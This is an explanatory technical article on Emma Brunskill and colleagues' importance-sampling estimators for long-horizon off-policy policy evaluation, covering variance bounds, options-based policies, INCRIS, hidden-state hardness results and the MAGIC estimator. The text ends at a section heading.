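# Emma Brunskill's importance-sampling methods for long-horizon off-policy policy evaluation

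## Estimating an untried policy from logged data, and why long horizons make it hard

Off-policy policy evaluation estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using a log of past decisions and their results under a different rule. It is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. Often there is no acceptable way to try the new rule. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), for example, evaluates treatment rules for intensive care on old patient records because testing them on live patients is infeasible.

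Emma Brunskill, a computer scientist at Stanford University, has worked on this problem with several co-authors. On her university web page, she describes her goal as AI systems that learn to make good decisions from few samples, and names health care and education as the motivation. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, call the ability to predict performance before use "crucial to the responsible use of reinforcement learning algorithms", since a bad rule for choosing a patient's treatment or a student's curriculum can do harm while it runs. Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, studied problems with many decisions. A tutoring program makes dozens of choices about what to show a student, and a dialogue system may need dozens of replies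 to get through one conversation. Importance sampling, the standard statistical tool for evaluating an untried policy, can fail badly over that many decisions.

### Three basic estimators

At each step the decision-maker is in some state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. In a tutoring program, the state might be the student's answers so far, the action the next exercise, and the reward a test score at the end. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is one logged sequence of states, actions and rewards, and the horizon, $H$, is the number of decisions in it. The behavior policy, $\pi_b$, is the policy that produced the log. The goal is to estimate the value $V$ of a new policy, called the evaluation policy, $\pi_e$. Its value is the total reward it would earn on average.

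The plain average of the logged rewards estimates the value of the wrong policy, $\pi_b$. Importance sampling repairs this by giving more weight to trajectories that $\pi_e$ would have made more likely, and less to the others. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, set out the versions that later work builds on. All of them use a running product of probability ratios,

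$$\rho_t=\prod_{u=1}^{t}\frac{\pi_e(a_u\mid s_u)}{\pi_b(a_u\mid s_u)},$$

where $s_u$ and $a_u$ are the state and action at step $u$. The product over the whole trajectory, $\rho_H$, is its importance weight. Suppose there are two actions, equally likely under $\pi_b$, while $\pi_e$ gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. Each use of the first action multiplies the weight by 1.6 and each use of the second multiplies it by 0.4. A trajectory of three first actions gets a weight of about 4.1, because it is 4.1 times as likely under the new policy as under the old.

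Ordinary importance sampling multiplies each trajectory's total reward by its weight and averages over the $n$ trajectories:

$$\hat V_{\text{ordinary}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_H^{(i)}\sum_{t=1}^{H}r_t^{(i)}.$$

This estimator is unbiased: its average over all the logs that might have arisen equals the true value. The proof is a cancellation. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's own probabilities for the starting state, each next state and each reward. The environment's factors are the same under both policies, so they drop out of the ratio, and $\rho_H$ equals $\Pr_e(\tau)/\Pr_b(\tau)$. Writing $G(\tau)$ for the total reward,

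$$\mathbb{E}_b[\rho_H G]=\sum_\tau \Pr\nolimits_b(\tau)\,\frac{\Pr_e(\tau)}{\Pr_b(\tau)}\,G(\tau)=\sum_\tau \Pr\nolimits_e(\tau)\,G(\tau)=V.$$

Per-decision importance sampling starts from the observation that a reward at step 3 cannot depend on an action at step 7. It therefore weights each reward only by the ratios up to that reward:

$$\hat V_{\text{per-decision}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\rho_t^{(i)}r_t^{(i)}.$$

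The omitted ratios average to 1 whatever happened earlier, so the per-decision estimator stays unbiased. It often has lower variance than ordinary importance sampling, but not always. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) constructed a two-step problem in which ordinary importance sampling has a variance of 0.12 and the per-decision version 0.2448. The variance can be higher because of how the weighted rewards vary together. For example, if every trajectory earns +1 and then −1, the total is always 0 and the ordinary estimate is exactly right, but the per-decision estimate multiplies the two rewards by different weights, so they no longer cancel.

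Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of trajectories:

$$\hat V_{\text{weighted}}=\frac{\sum_{i}\rho_H^{(i)}\sum_{t}r_t^{(i)}}{\sum_{i}\rho_H^{(i)}}.$$

When an unlikely trajectory has a huge weight, that weight now appears in the denominator too, which, as Precup and colleagues explain, makes the estimate vary less. It also introduces some bias. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is just that trajectory's reward, which reflects the old policy. As the log grows, the estimate moves toward the value of the new policy. Thomas and Brunskill describe the same shift in a more elaborate weighted estimator of their own, and regard it as predictable and sometimes even desirable.

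Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how one scores an estimator. Variance measures how much the estimate scatters from one possible log to the next, and bias is the gap between its average and the truth. Mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, combines them:

$$\text{mean squared error}=\text{variance}+\text{bias}^2.$$

A slightly biased estimator with low variance has a lower mean squared error than an unbiased one with high variance. Thomas and Brunskill therefore want estimators to have low mean squared error and strong consistency, meaning that the estimate converges to the true value with probability one as the amount of data grows. All three estimators here are consistent, but consistency doesn't limit how much data they need to get close to the true value.

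### What importance sampling requires

Because the environment's probabilities cancel, importance sampling needs no model of how students learn or how patients respond to a drug. The log can also omit part of the state that affects the outcome, such as a student's mood, and the weights remain correct as long as the behavior policy did not act on it. If a teacher noticed the mood and chose exercises accordingly, the recorded probabilities are wrong and so are the weights. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain that importance sampling tolerates such omissions because it ignores state and works with a branching tree of whole trajectories.

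Importance sampling requires the action probabilities of the policy that generated the data, $\pi_b$, because they appear in every ratio. A program that randomizes its choices can log these probabilities. Doctors don't choose treatments by sampling from known probabilities, so a clinical analyst usually has to estimate $\pi_b$ from the records, and the resulting value estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

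The policies must also overlap, meaning that any action $\pi_e$ might take in a state must have a positive probability under $\pi_b$ in that state. If the old tutoring program never put decimals before fractions, we cannot learn what happens when a program does by reweighting the old program's logs. Thomas and Brunskill note that this assumption typically rules out behavior policies that always take the same action in the same state. Overlap is a weak condition, since a probability of one in a million satisfies it, and the horizon problem arises even when the behavior policy took every action often.

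### The two-chain example

Guo and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a small artificial environment whose states form an upper and a lower chain. Every trajectory starts at the beginning of the upper chain. Of the two actions, $a_1$ moves one step along the upper chain, and $a_2$ drops to the lower chain permanently. The only reward is 1, for taking $a_1$ at the $H$-th state of the upper chain, so a trajectory earns it only by choosing $a_1$ all $H$ times. The behavior policy picks each action with probability 1/2. The evaluation policy always picks $a_1$, so its true value is 1.

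With $H=10$, a logged trajectory matches the evaluation policy with probability $(1/2)^{10}=1/1{,}024$. If it matches, each of its ten ratios is $1/(1/2)=2$, so its weight is $2^{10}=1{,}024$. A single trajectory therefore gives an estimate of 1,024 with probability 1/1,024, and 0 otherwise. The mean of this estimate is 1, as it must be for an unbiased estimator. Its mean square is $1{,}024^2/1{,}024=1{,}024$, so its variance is $1{,}024-1^2=1{,}023$. Averaging $n$ independent trajectories reduces the variance to $1{,}023/n$.

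The same calculation gives a variance of $(2^H-1)/n$ for any horizon $H$. Because the estimator is unbiased, this is also its mean squared error. The per-decision estimator has the same error here, since it coincides with the ordinary one when the only reward comes at the very end. This proves Theorem 1 of the 2017 paper, that the mean squared error of per-decision importance sampling can be $\Omega(2^H)$, which means that it can grow at least in proportion to $2^H$. Reducing the typical error to 0.1, a tenth of the true value, takes about 102,000 trajectories at $H=10$ and about 105 million at $H=20$. It takes about $10^{17}$ at $H=50$, which is still a modest number of decisions for a tutoring program.

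Weighted importance sampling looks as if it should escape, because a matching trajectory's weight of $2^H$ cancels against the denominator. One technical wrinkle needs attention first. If no trajectory in the log matches, every weight is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Guo and colleagues get around this by letting $\pi_e$ choose $a_1$ with probability arbitrarily close to 1 instead of exactly 1. The estimate is then 0 when the log contains no match, and practically 1 as soon as it contains a single one. The probability of no match is

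$$B=\left(1-\frac{1}{2^H}\right)^n.$$

The estimate is off by 1 with probability $B$ and otherwise correct, so its mean squared error and the size of its bias both equal $B$. Solving for $n$ gives $n\approx 2^H\ln(1/B)$. Weighted importance sampling can therefore need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories to shrink its mean squared error by a constant factor (Theorem 2). Halving the error takes about 710 trajectories at $H=10$ and about 727,000 at $H=20$.

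Putting numbers into the two formulas shows where weighting helps in this environment. The entries are mean squared errors.

| Trajectories | Ordinary, H = 10 | Weighted, H = 10 | Ordinary, H = 20 | Weighted, H = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.2 | 0.91 | 10,486 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 0.38 | 1,049 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.00006 | 105 | 0.99 |

The weighted estimator is better in every row, and much better once the log is several times larger than $2^H$. Below that size, the improvement has little practical value. Estimating 0 without using the log would give a mean squared error of 1, and at $H=20$ the weighted estimator hardly improves on that with 10,000 trajectories.

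The error also doesn't show up in the sample variance. At $H=20$, a set of 10,000 trajectories contains no match 99 times out of 100. All 10,000 weighted rewards are then zero, and so is their sample variance. The estimate looks stable but is badly wrong, which makes any confidence bound that relies on the observed spread unreliable.

### How typical the worst case is

Both theorems establish only that bad cases exist. Guo and colleagues present them as special cases of an earlier result by Lihong Li, Rémi Munos and Csaba Szepesvári, and give simpler proofs. The example is harsh because its single reward comes only after a long run of correct choices and the evaluation policy never deviates from them. Milder problems are not necessarily safe.

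The earlier policies, which split their choices 50–50 and 80–20, disagree only moderately, and neither excludes an action. The squared ratio at each step averages $\tfrac12(1.6^2+0.4^2)=1.36$, so the variance of the importance weight over $H$ steps is $1.36^H-1$, or about 21 at ten steps and about 4.75 million at fifty. A typical fifty-step trajectory, with 25 actions of each kind, has a weight of roughly 0.000014. The average weight is still 1, but a few very rare trajectories account for nearly all of it.

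Liu and colleagues proved that the variance of ordinary importance sampling grows at least exponentially once the horizon is long enough, provided that the two policies differ, the process settles into a stable long-run distribution of states, and the individual ratios stay within fixed bounds. The lower bound grows faster when the policies are further apart. The importance weight of a trajectory also tends to zero with probability one as the trajectory lengthens, even though its expected value never changes. The growth can cause numerical problems even before it causes statistical ones. In the experiments of *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), importance-sampling values often exceeded the largest number the computer could represent and became infinite.

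The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends heavily on how close the two policies are. Jiang and Xie give an upper bound on the squared error that is proportional to $C^H/n$, where $C$ is the largest ratio any single action can produce. With a hundred decisions and $C=1.01$, the factor $C^H$ is 2.7 and importance sampling works well. With $C=1.1$, it is nearly 14,000. Long horizons are thus manageable for small adjustments to an existing policy, but much less so for the large changes that people most want to check in advance.

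In the two-chain example, when no logged trajectory reaches the reward, the log contains no information about it, and any method without outside knowledge would have to guess. Jiang and Xie describe a case where the problem lies in importance sampling rather than in the data. Their environment has two actions and one state that always leads back to itself, and the behavior policy chooses between the actions at random. A moderate log shows what each action earns, which is enough to work out the value of any policy over any horizon. But if the evaluation policy always takes the same action, the variance of importance sampling still grows exponentially with the horizon, because the method relies on whole sequences that match and cannot pool information from single steps.

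Using the state in this way assumes that the data record it fully, which importance sampling does not require. A student's understanding or a patient's underlying condition is seldom fully recorded. According to *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026), efficient methods exist when the analyst observes every state through which long-term effects pass, but generic methods without such states generally have variance that grows exponentially with the horizon. Guo and colleagues instead sought to reduce variance by using policies built from options (sub-policies that run for several steps) and by covariance testing, a rule for dropping part of an importance weight when the resulting bias is small enough.

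## What the proofs show about reducing the variance

Each option has a rule for where it may start and another for when it stops. A tutoring program might have one option that teaches fractions for five exercises and another that reviews old material for five exercises. An options-based policy picks an option, follows it until it stops, and then picks the next one. An ordinary action is an option that lasts one step.

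### Policies built from options

Theorem 3 of Guo and colleagues rewrites per-decision importance sampling for the case where both the old and the new policy are built from options. Let $\mu_b(o\mid s)$ and $\mu_e(o\mid s)$ be the probabilities with which the behavior and evaluation policies pick option $o$ in state $s$. The choice of options contributes the product

$$w_t=\prod_{u=1}^{t}\frac{\mu_e(o_u\mid s_u)}{\mu_b(o_u\mid s_u)}$$

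to the weight on the rewards of the $t$-th option. If an option's internal policy has changed, each action inside it contributes the usual ratio as well. Inside an unchanged option, the action probabilities are the same under both policies, so every ratio is 1 and drops out.

The printed formula needs a correction because it weights an option's rewards by $w_t$ and the ratios inside that option, but omits the ratios inside earlier options that have changed. Suppose the first option used to end in a good or a bad state equally often, and its new version always ends in the good one. An unchanged second option then earns 1 from the good state and 0 from the bad one. The true value is 1, but the printed formula gives 1/2 because it leaves the second option's reward unweighted. To be unbiased, the estimator must also multiply all later rewards by the ratios from a changed option. The theorem's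 two corollaries still hold because they already count all of these ratios.

Corollary 1 covers a new policy that picks among the same options with different probabilities. Only the product $w_t$ remains, and it has at most $H/J$ factors if every option lasts at least $J$ steps. The worst-case variance therefore falls from order $2^H$ to order $2^{H/J}$, or from about $10^{15}$ to 1,024 with 50 decisions and five-step options. In the two-chain problem, this would reduce the number of logged trajectories needed for a typical error of 0.1 from about $10^{17}$ to about 102,000.

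Corollary 2 covers the reverse case, in which the probabilities of picking options stay the same but the policies inside some options change. Only the steps spent in changed options produce ratios. If a trajectory contains at most $K$ such steps, the worst-case variance is of order $2^K$. Revising a three-step option that occurs once per trajectory gives $2^3=8$, however long the trajectory is. If that option occurs ten times, $K$ is 30 and the worst-case variance is of order $2^{30}$, or about a billion.

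Both results require that an options-based policy produced the log. Cutting an ordinary log into blocks of five actions and calling each block an option doesn't reduce the variance. A policy that picks between two actions at random produces each of the 32 possible blocks with probability 1/32, so a matching block has a ratio of 32, and ten of them multiply to $2^{50}$ again. The reduction comes from the old policy choosing among only a few options. Corollary 1 is therefore most useful to someone who is still designing the program that will collect the data. The drawback is that the log can be used to evaluate fewer policies, since the new policy can't use an option that the old one never picked.

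### Cutting a trajectory in two

Sometimes an option ends in the same distribution of states under both policies, even though it gets there differently. Guo and colleagues call such an option stationary. Their example is a robot that drives to a fixed location, where a new version of the option takes a faster route. Let $s^*$ be the state in which the option ends, $G_2$ the total reward after that point, and $\hat G_2$ the per-decision estimate of $G_2$ that starts its product of ratios afresh at $s^*$. Then

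$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_e[G_2]&=\sum_s \Pr\nolimits_e(s^*=s)\,\mathbb{E}_e[G_2\mid s^*=s]\\&=\sum_s \Pr\nolimits_b(s^*=s)\,\mathbb{E}_b[\hat G_2\mid s^*=s]=\mathbb{E}_b[\hat G_2].\end{aligned}$$

The second line replaces $\Pr_e$ with $\Pr_b$ because the option is stationary, and replaces $G_2$ with its estimate because importance sampling is unbiased from any fixed starting state. The result is Theorem 4, by which the analyst can weight the two parts of the trajectory separately and add the results. The policies may differ in any way before and after the cut.

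For a 50-step trajectory with two equally likely actions at each step, a cut in the middle lowers the largest possible weight from $2^{50}$ to $2^{25}$, about 34 million, which is still far too large. But if a stationary option ends every five steps, repeated cuts keep every weight at or below 32.

The log records where the option ends only under the old policy. Only knowledge of the problem can establish that it will end the same way under the new policy, such as knowing that a robot arm always returns to a default position. The endings must also match in anything unrecorded that affects later rewards. For example, two students may finish a chapter with the same test score, but one may be more tired. If trajectories stop at a fixed step, the time remaining also matters, because a faster option leaves more steps to earn rewards.

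### The covariance test

Starting the product afresh amounts to dropping all the earlier ratios. To find out when this is safe in general, Guo and colleagues split the weight on a reward $r$ into two factors, $W_1$ and $W_2$, and ask what happens if they drop $W_1$. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}(W_1W_2r)&=\mathbb{E}(W_1)\,\mathbb{E}(W_2r)+\mathrm{Cov}(W_1,W_2r)\\&=\mathbb{E}(W_2r)+\mathrm{Cov}(W_1,W_2r).\end{aligned}$$

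The last step uses $\mathbb{E}(W_1)=1$. Each ratio averages to 1 over the old policy's choices, because $\sum_a \pi_b(a\mid s)\,\pi_e(a\mid s)/\pi_b(a\mid s)=\sum_a\pi_e(a\mid s)=1$. This holds if $W_1$ contains the ratios from fixed steps or states, but not if the analyst selects ratios by their size. If ratios of 1.6 and 0.4 are equally likely, dropping only the large ones would make $W_1$ equal 1.6 half the time and 1 otherwise, which averages 1.3.

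The left-hand side is the true expected reward under the new policy, so dropping $W_1$ causes a bias equal in size to the covariance. If the covariance is zero, dropping the ratios causes no bias.

A three-state problem from the same paper illustrates both outcomes. Each round begins in $s_1$, where action $a_1$ earns +1 and leads to $s_2$, while $a_2$ earns −1 and leads to $s_3$. The next action has no effect, since either choice earns −2 in $s_2$ or +2 in $s_3$ before a new round begins. Suppose the old policy picks actions at random and the new one picks $a_1$ with probability 0.8. The second reward of a round then averages $0.8\times(-2)+0.2\times 2=-1.2$ under the new policy. Without the first action's ratio, the estimate averages 0, because the old policy reaches $s_2$ and $s_3$ equally often. The covariance between that ratio and the second reward is −1.2, so the estimator has to keep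 the ratio.

Ratios from earlier rounds have zero covariance with the reward, since every round starts from the same state whatever happened before. In the fiftieth round, dropping them leaves two of the 100 ratios and reduces the variance of the weighted reward from one trajectory from about $9\times10^{13}$ to about 6. In Guo and colleagues' own version, the rounds are weakly linked because each visit to $s_2$ raises the later rewards there by 0.01. Dropping the ratios from earlier rounds then biases the estimate of the last reward by about 0.12, which is small given how much the variance falls.

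### INCRIS

Incremental Importance Sampling, or INCRIS, uses the covariance test to decide how many ratios to keep. It treats each reward $r_t$ in turn:

1. For every $k$ from 0 to $t$, split the weight into $B_k$, the product of the most recent $k$ ratios, and $A_k$, the product of all the older ones.
2. Estimate the bias from dropping $A_k$, which is $\mathrm{Cov}(A_k,B_kr_t)$, and the variance from keeping $B_k$.
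3. Choose the $k$ with the lowest squared covariance plus variance, which is an estimate of the mean squared error.
4. Average $B_kr_t$ over all trajectories, using that $k$.

The sum of these averages over $t$ is the estimated value of the policy.

Guo and colleagues prove that INCRIS is strongly consistent. As the log grows, the variance of an average over $n$ trajectories goes to zero, so each score tends to the squared covariance. Keeping all $t$ ratios gives a covariance of zero, so at least one score tends to zero. Because $k$ can take only finitely many values, INCRIS eventually always picks one that causes no bias, and its estimate converges to the true value by the law of large numbers.

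For this argument to work, the variance term must be $\mathrm{Var}(B_kr_t)/n$. The printed pseudocode omits the division by $n$, and the proof says that $\mathrm{Var}(B_kr_t)$ itself converges to zero, which the variance of a single trajectory's weighted reward does not do. The difference matters even in the three-state problem. These are the exact scores for the second reward of the first round:

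| Ratios kept | Squared covariance | Variance, one trajectory | Score as printed | Score with n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.44 | 4.00 | 5.44 | 1.48 |
| 1 | 1.44 | 5.44 | 6.88 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 0 | 5.96 | 5.96 | 0.06 |

As printed, the rule keeps no ratios however large the log is, and the estimate converges to 0 instead of −1.2. With the division, the rule correctly keeps both ratios. The omission is probably a slip, since Bossens and Thomas (2022), in *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*, reuse the covariance test with the variance of the average over $n$ trajectories, and Thomas co-wrote both papers.

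Consistency does little to guarantee accuracy on logs of realistic size, because the covariance is itself hard to estimate. It equals $\mathbb{E}(A_kB_kr_t)-\mathbb{E}(B_kr_t)$, and the first term is the same full importance-sampling average that was hard to estimate in the first place. Over a long horizon, $A_k$ is close to zero in almost every trajectory, so the estimated covariance is usually close to zero whether or not the old ratios matter. In the two-chain problem, if no logged trajectory matches, every estimated covariance is zero and INCRIS returns 0.

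INCRIS, too, can drop only the oldest ratios. Bossens and Thomas point out that the tenth decision in one trajectory may have nothing to do with the tenth in another, and propose state-based importance sampling, which drops the ratios of chosen states wherever they occur. In the three-state problem, it could drop the ratios in $s_2$ and $s_3$, where the action has no effect, which would lower the variance of the second reward from 5.96 to 4. Their upper bound on the variance grows exponentially with the largest number of visits to the states whose ratios are kept, instead of with the full horizon. The improvement is large only if most steps in a trajectory are in states whose ratios can be dropped.

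### Why fewer ratios can mean more variance

INCRIS scores each reward separately, so it ignores the covariance between weighted rewards, which can make the per-decision estimator worse than the ordinary one. Liu and colleagues show that it can do the same to stationary importance sampling, which replaces the product of ratios with a single ratio comparing how often the two policies visit a given state and action. (It has no special connection with stationary options.)

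Both happen in one of their two-step problems. At each step, $a_2$ earns 1 and $a_1$ earns 0, and the first action has no effect on the second step. The old policy picks at random, and the new one picks $a_2$ with probability 0.4. The true value is 0.8, and all three estimators are unbiased. Splitting each variance into its parts gives:

| Estimator | Variance of first weighted reward | Variance of second weighted reward | Twice their covariance | Total variance |
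|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1728 | 0.1728 | −0.1152 | 0.2304 |
| Per-decision | 0.1600 | 0.1728 | −0.0640 | 0.2688 |
| Stationary | 0.1600 | 0.1600 | 0 | 0.3200 |

Removing ratios makes each weighted reward less variable, but it also removes a negative covariance that was reducing the total variance by more. A trajectory that takes $a_2$ twice earns the highest total, 2, and is less likely under the new policy. Ordinary importance sampling multiplies that total by 0.64, which pulls it toward the average. Stationary importance sampling multiplies it by 0.8, which leaves it farther from the average. Given the exact covariances, INCRIS would keep one ratio for each reward. That makes it the same as stationary importance sampling here, which has the highest variance of the three estimators.

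Liu and colleagues also give conditions that rule out such reversals. The per-decision estimator's variance is no higher than the ordinary estimator's if trajectories with larger weights also tend to have larger weighted rewards. They expect this condition to hold when the new policy is close to optimal.

### What happens as the horizon grows

Over long horizons, the ranking is clearer. Under the conditions described earlier, the variance of ordinary importance sampling grows exponentially. The variance of the per-decision version does too, unless later rewards shrink quickly. They can shrink through a discount factor $\gamma$, which multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. If $\gamma$ times the largest single ratio is at most 1, the per-decision variance is at most of order $H^2$. With a largest ratio of 1.6, meeting this condition requires a $\gamma$ of at most 0.625. A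 reward ten steps away then counts for less than 1% of its undiscounted value, so the horizon is effectively short.

Stationary importance sampling needs no such discounting. Let $d_t^b(s,a)$ and $d_t^e(s,a)$ be the probabilities that the old and new policies are in state $s$ and take action $a$ at step $t$. The estimator is

$$\hat V_{\text{stationary}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\frac{d_t^e(s_t^{(i)},a_t^{(i)})}{d_t^b(s_t^{(i)},a_t^{(i)})}\,r_t^{(i)}.$$

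Liu and colleagues show that the visitation ratio is the average of the usual product over all the ways of reaching state $s$ and taking action $a$. Jiang and Xie describe a problem with one state and two actions in which the product reaches $2^H$, while the visitation ratio is 2 for the action that the new policy always takes and 0 for the other. If the visitation ratios are known and bounded, and some technical conditions hold, the variance is at most of order $H^2$.

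In general, the variance cannot be guaranteed to grow more slowly than $H^2$. Suppose the first action leads either to a chain with a reward of 1 at every step or to a chain with no reward. The old policy chooses between them at random, and the new one always takes the rewarding chain. Each trajectory gives an estimate of $2H$ or 0 with equal probability, so the variance is $H^2$. The true value is $H$, so the typical error with $n$ trajectories is $1/\sqrt n$ of the true value at any horizon, or about 10% with a hundred trajectories.

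In practice, the analyst has to estimate the visitation ratios. Jiang and Xie describe one approach, which is to search for weights under which the flow into each state balances the flow out of it. The analyst has to supply a set of candidate weight functions and a second set for testing the balance. If both sets are rich enough, the error bound has no exponential factor. The optimization can be difficult with neural networks, which Jiang and Xie give as one reason these methods are not more popular.

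### Hidden states

The visitation ratio can replace the product only if the recorded state is Markov, meaning that the future depends on the past only through that state. If a log of the three-state problem recorded $s_2$ and $s_3$ as the same state, stationary importance sampling would give the second reward an average of 0 instead of −1.2. Ordinary importance sampling would still be right on average.

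Treating the entire history as the state makes the process Markov, but the visitation ratio of a history is the original product of per-step ratios. Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, studied when fitting a model of the environment, including its hidden states, can do better. They assumed that the true model is among a given set of candidates, that the logged data cover the hidden states well, and that later observations help to reveal those states. Under these assumptions, the amount of data needed is polynomial in the horizon if the old policy reacts only to the current observation. They conjectured, but did not prove, that the problem is intractable when the old policy also reacts to history and it takes several later observations to reveal the state.

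Two papers from autumn 2026 proved the conjecture. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) constructs an example in which an agent moves along a corridor in one of two lanes that look identical. Continuing keeps the agent in its lane, while either of two gates puts it in a fixed lane. The reward comes at the end and depends on the lane. Two candidate environments differ only in which lane the first "continue" leads to. The new policy always continues, so its value is 1/4 in one environment and 3/4 in the other. A logged trajectory that passes through a gate gives no information about which environment is real. Only a fraction $\tfrac13(\tfrac23)^{H-2}$ of the trajectories avoid every gate, about one in 22,000 at $H=24$.

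Any estimator therefore needs on the order of $(3/2)^H$ trajectories, even if the analyst knows both candidates completely and the old policy gives every action a probability of at least 1/6. To be right 90% of the time, the best possible estimator needs 43 trajectories at $H=4$ and 143,982 at $H=24$. Jajoo verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. *Revealing After Overwriting* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different construction that requires on the order of $4^{H-1}$ trajectories. No reweighting scheme can avoid these requirements, because smaller datasets lack the necessary information.

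The corridor is hard because the effect of the first action lasts until the end. If the effects of past states and actions fade over time, an estimator can safely drop old ratios even when some states are hidden. Hu and Wager (2021) proved this in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability* for an estimator that, like INCRIS, keeps only recent ratios. They assumed that the old policy's action probabilities are known and depend only on the current observation, and they estimated the long-run average reward. The error falls as a power of the total number of logged steps, and no estimator can achieve a better rate under the same assumptions. The power depends on how fast past effects fade and how much the policies overlap.

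Suppose the bias from dropping old ratios shrinks by a factor of $e$ for every five ratios kept, while each ratio kept multiplies the variance by 1.36, as in the example with 80–20 choices. If we keep the number of ratios that minimizes the mean squared error, cutting that error by a factor of ten takes roughly 60 times as much data, compared with ten times for an ordinary average.

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric*, use a different kind of structure. Two histories may lead to nearly the same beliefs about the hidden state. If the policy and its value change only slightly when those beliefs do, grouping such histories in the analysis can keep the error bounds from growing exponentially. Estimating a narrower quantity also helps. The method in *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* estimates only the effect of a very small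 change in how often deliveries are late. It weights one delivery at a time and adds up the customer's outcomes over a limited period afterward, so it never multiplies ratios. The error from ignoring later outcomes shrinks exponentially as the period gets longer, provided that customers eventually forget a late delivery.

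## What simulations found, by the authors and by others

In a simulator, researchers can run the evaluation policy as often as they like, so they know its true value and can measure the error of every estimate. Brunskill and her co-authors tested their methods this way on small artificial problems. Other researchers later tried some of the methods on harder problems.

### MAGIC: blending importance sampling with a model

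Before the work on options, Thomas and Brunskill tried to reduce variance with a model of the environment. An analyst can fit such a model to the log and use it to estimate the new policy's return. These estimates vary little from one log to the next, but they are biased if the model leaves out something important.

They started from the doubly robust estimator, which Nan Jiang and Lihong Li had adapted to sequences of decisions. It begins with the model's prediction and uses importance weights only to correct it. Thomas and Brunskill's weighted version is

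$$\frac1n\sum_{i}\hat v(s_1^{(i)})+\sum_i\sum_t w_t^{(i)}\left[r_t^{(i)}-\hat q(s_t^{(i)},a_t^{(i)})+\hat v(s_{t+1}^{(i)})\right].$$

Here $\hat v(s)$ is the model's prediction of the total future reward from state $s$ under the new policy, and $\hat q(s,a)$ is the same prediction after taking action $a$. The weight $w_t$ is a trajectory's running product $\rho_t$ divided by the sum of these products over all trajectories. The bracket is the model's prediction error for one step. With a perfect model and no randomness in the environment, every bracket is zero, so the weights have no effect. If outcomes are random, the brackets are rarely exactly zero even with a perfect model, and large weights amplify this noise.

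Their main estimator, MAGIC (model and guided importance sampling combining), computes a whole series of estimates. At one extreme is the model alone, and at the other is the full formula above. In between, importance sampling handles the rewards of the first $j$ steps and the model predicts the rest. A larger $j$ generally means less bias and more variance. MAGIC averages these estimates with non-negative weights $x_j$ that add up to 1, chosen to minimize

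$$x^\top\left(\hat\Omega+\hat b\,\hat b^\top\right)x,$$

which is an estimate of the blend's mean squared error. The matrix $\hat\Omega$ contains the estimated variances and covariances, and the vector $\hat b$ contains the estimated biases.

The biases are hard to estimate because they depend on the unknown true value. Thomas and Brunskill put a 50% confidence interval around the full weighted estimate and measure each candidate's bias as its distance from that interval. With little data the interval is wide, so most candidates seem to have little bias and MAGIC gives more weight to those with low variance. As the log grows, the interval narrows around the true value and MAGIC stops relying on a biased model. This makes it strongly consistent under mild conditions.

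Two of their test problems, ModelFail and ModelWin, show when this helps. In ModelFail, the states look identical in the log. The first action leads to a reward of either +1 or −1, and the second action has no effect. The old policy picks the good first action 88% of the time and the new policy 12%, so the new policy's true value is about −0.76. Because the states look identical, the model treats the reward as unrelated to the action and assigns every policy the same positive value. Its error levels off as the data grows, while the error of the weighted doubly robust estimator keeps falling. In ModelWin, the model quickly becomes accurate and beats that estimator. MAGIC comes close to the better method on both problems.

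In the third problem, Hybrid, part of the state is hidden only early in each trajectory, as when a tutoring program has yet to determine what a student knows. MAGIC outperformed both the model and the weighted doubly robust estimator. A version of MAGIC that could mix only those two did relatively poorly, so much of the gain came from the intermediate estimates.

A year later, Guo and colleagues objected that, on long horizons, estimators of this kind either have high variance or rely entirely on the model and inherit its bias. Hybrid suits MAGIC because the model fails early, while the products of ratios are still short. If a model instead went wrong at step 80, importance sampling would have to cover the first 80 steps and multiply 80 ratios. ModelFail has only two decisions, so it is too short to show this problem. Guo and colleagues left MAGIC out of their experiments, so they didn't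 test their objection either.

Brunskill's group later developed *OPERA* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2024), a more general method that can combine any set of estimators. It allows negative weights so that biases in the same direction can cancel, and it estimates errors by bootstrapping, or recomputing each estimate on many random resamples of the log. In a simulator of sepsis treatment with 200 logged trajectories, *OPERA* had a mean squared error of 0.221, compared with 0.245 for the best of the three estimators it combined. Estimating bias with MAGIC's method instead raised the error to 0.266.

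Neither MAGIC's method of estimating errors nor the bootstrap was reliable. In a version of the simulator with hidden states, one model-free estimator had a true error of 0.098, which MAGIC's method estimated as 0.495 and the bootstrap as 0.016. Nie and colleagues also reported good results on long robot-control tasks, but there they blended four versions of a method that learns values with a neural network and did not include importance sampling.

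### The three experiments of 2017

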